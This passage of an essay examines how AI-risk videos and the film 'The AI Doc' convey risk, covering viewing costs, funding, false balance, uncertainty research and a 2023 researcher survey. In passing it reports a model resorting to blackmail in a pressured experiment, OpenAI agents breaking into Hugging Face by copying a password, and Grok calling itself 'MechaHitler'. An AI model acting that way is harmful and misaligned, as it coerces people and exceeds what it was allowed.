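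In July 2025 the same non-profit turned the scenario into a video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, the first on a YouTube channel called AI in Context. 80,000 Hours wanted the broader public to join the discussion about fast progress in AI, according to its article *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025). Chana and Floyd write in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that the channel should entertain and energise people as well as inform them. The host, Aric Floyd, used to be an actor, and the video looks more like a film than a lecture.

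The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The table compares the results with those of the team's second video, about a real event in 2025, when Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".

| | AI 2027 scenario | Grok incident |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
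| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Cost per view | 1.8 cents | 6.4 cents |
| Cost per hour watched | 11 cents | 42 cents |

The first video had passed 10 million views by early 2026. One person can watch twice, so the cost per person must be somewhat higher than the cost per view. The average view of each video lasted about nine minutes. Many people therefore saw the opening of the AI 2027 story but not its ending or the advice after it.

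Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, put the cost of the first video lower, at $126,000, because they valued staff time differently. They wanted to compare channels by minutes watched per dollar. On the figures in the table, each dollar spent on the AI 2027 video bought 525 minutes of viewing (84 million ÷ 160,000). They estimate that a dollar spent on a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement buys about eight minutes, excluding production costs.

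They then multiplied each channel's minutes by three scores, for the importance of its audience, how well it conveys its message, and how closely that message matches what a donor wants to promote. These scores are largely personal judgements, and the underlying data were unreliable. One creator replied that his viewing figures were wrong by a factor of ten and that his listed costs were too high. His corrections raised his result from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389, a change large enough to make the ranking a poor basis for choosing between channels.

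Most of the money behind these channels comes from donors who want to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The largest funder of 80,000 Hours has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy also gave at least $2.8 million to Rational Animations, which makes cartoons about AI and other subjects. Rational Animations told Abramovitch and Chen that it had received about $4.4 million in total. Some of that total came from a fund attached to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Robert Miles, one of the first people to explain AI safety on YouTube, has received about $300,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

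Nobody has shown how these videos affect people's opinions. Percy pointed out in a comment on the cost estimates that YouTube reports how long people watch, but not whether they understood, changed their minds or acted. The team behind AI in Context has also acknowledged that it doesn't know whether its videos change behaviour. About 97% of the people who rated the AI 2027 video gave it a thumbs-up, but ratings don't measure a video's effect on opinions, and people who disliked the opening had little reason to stay and rate it.

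### A vivid story can be an unlikely one

Each detail added to a dramatised scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the previous ones have. The whole sequence then has about a 35% chance of happening (0.9^10). At 70% per step, the chance falls below 3%. A viewer absorbed in the story may not notice how unlikely the whole sequence is, because each step seems likely when it comes.

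This doesn't make catastrophe unlikely, since it could happen in many other ways, but it does mean that a film-maker should tell viewers whether they are watching a prediction or an illustration. Critics of the AI 2027 video complained that it didn't make clear enough how much the scenario depended on its authors' guesses. A later video from the same channel, about the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, did more to mark such guesses. Floyd explained where the makers agreed and disagreed with the book, and interviewed people with a range of views on it, including Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI to President Trump.

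### False balance and its opposite

Weiss-Blatt's main charge against *The AI Doc* is false balance, or presenting two views as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004), the best-known study of false balance, examined 636 articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. Climate scientists had by then largely agreed that humans were contributing, so readers of these articles would have thought the question more open than it was.

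The charge fits AI less well. Researchers have not reached any such agreement about extinction, so giving time to both the worried and the unworried is accurate. The charge is fairer for narrower questions that evidence can settle, such as how much water a county's data centres use.

*The AI Doc* is more open to the opposite criticism, that it draws too heavily on the extremes. Engadget describes whiplash between people who expect utopia and people who expect the end of humanity, and wanted more from Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who appears only briefly. Viewers shown two extremes tend to look for the truth halfway between them, but the halfway point depends on which guests the film-maker chose. If one guest puts the chance of extinction at 98% and another at zero, the midpoint is 49%. If the first guest were replaced by someone who says 20%, the midpoint would drop to 10%.

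Captions can also mislead. Weiss-Blatt makes a fair complaint that viewers never learn what some guests have proposed elsewhere, such as Yudkowsky's view that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But her own description of him is as selective as the ones she objects to. She introduces him as the author of a Harry Potter fan fiction, omitting that he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has worked on AI risk for decades.

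Viewers also need to know what guests stand to gain. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis lead companies that profit if people believe AI is powerful. Harris appears as a voice between the two camps, and the film closes with his call to action. Weiss-Blatt reports that Harris's organisation had received $500,000, partly for work on messaging, from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Harris also approached the producers about AI after ChatGPT came out, and told the Associated Press that he hoped the film would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth'" for AI (Newsday). None of this makes him wrong, but one line on the screen would let viewers take it into account.

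### Facts, forecasts and opinions

People in documentaries often mix facts, forecasts and opinions, and viewers may give all three the same weight. The table sorts some of the claims in *The AI Doc*.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What a viewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A model resorted to blackmail | Fact about an experiment | The victim was fictional and the researchers applied heavy pressure |
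| Sandwiches are more regulated than AI | Comparison offered as fact | Which laws the speaker is counting |
| AI will give every home a doctor | Forecast | By when, and who would pay |
| Some children "won't see high school" | Forecast reported second-hand | Who made it, and how many experts agree |
| Now is the best time to have a child | Opinion based on forecasts | Which forecasts the speaker believes |

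When an interviewee in *The AI Doc* raises the possibility of a robot uprising, Roher and Tyrell cut to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Many viewers will enjoy the joke, but the clips suggest that the danger is metal soldiers who hate people, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were programs with no bodies. A screen recording or simple drawing of a program copying a password would be less exciting but closer to what worries researchers. Filmmakers may need to take more care with images than with verbs, since Hou and colleagues found that human terms such as "think" made little difference to readers' views.

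### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Film-makers may leave out uncertainty because they fear viewers will stop believing them. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, they showed 5,780 people figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but giving it as a range of numbers reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, and less than vague words did.

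The guests in *The AI Doc* mostly express uncertainty in words rather than numbers. Pulliam-Moore reports that when Roher asks whether an apocalypse is coming, the alarmed experts often answer with some version of "maybe" or "probably". Those words can mean anything from a one in ten chance to nine in ten, so viewers supply their own number.

The BBC experiment's findings may not hold for AI, because an unemployment figure comes from one office with a known margin of error, while estimates of extinction risk come from experts who disagree with each other. A 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reports of disagreement among experts tend to have worse effects on an audience than ranges or probabilities do. A film-maker who is open about the disagreement over AI may therefore lose some trust, but could lose more by hiding it, because viewers can easily find another expert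 who contradicts the first.

### One survey, three sentences

The same results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers can mislead in opposite directions. According to Kestin and Soares, 2,778 researchers took part, and 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

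The two figures differ because a few high answers pull up a mean but not a median. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 44 and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, as in the survey, yet seven of the ten would have given 10% or less. The real answers must have been lopsided too. Because the median was 5%, the lower half averaged no more than 5%, so the upper half averaged at least 27% (2 × 16.2 − 5).

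A campaigner could write:

> AI experts say there is a one-in-six chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

This presents the mean as a shared opinion, although at least half of the researchers gave 5% or less. It also omits the part of the question about disempowerment, which people could survive, and gives no date.

Somebody who wanted to reassure people could write:

> Most AI experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe is tiny.

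At least half of the researchers gave a figure of 5% or less, but few people would call a 5% chance of their plane crashing tiny. The sentence also leaves out the researchers who gave much higher figures.

A fair version is longer:

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, at least half gave a 5% or lower chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The average was 16% because some gave much higher estimates.

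Even these figures are judgements, with no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. The researchers who answered may also differ from those who did not. The survey is now three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Kestin and Soares still used it as their benchmark in March 2026, but warned about its age. A newer survey with the same wording would be a better source. Until there is one, it is best to give the survey's year when citing its figures.

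Straight after Harris's remark about his friends' children, a narrator could have said, "In 2023, at least half of the AI researchers surveyed put the chance of a permanent catastrophe at one in twenty or less. Some put it far higher." That takes about ten seconds to read aloud, and it would have shown viewers that these friends were far more pessimistic than the typical researcher in the survey. The survey's estimates are for a catastrophe at any time, and a catastrophe by about 2040, when a child born in 2026 will reach high school, can't be more likely than that.
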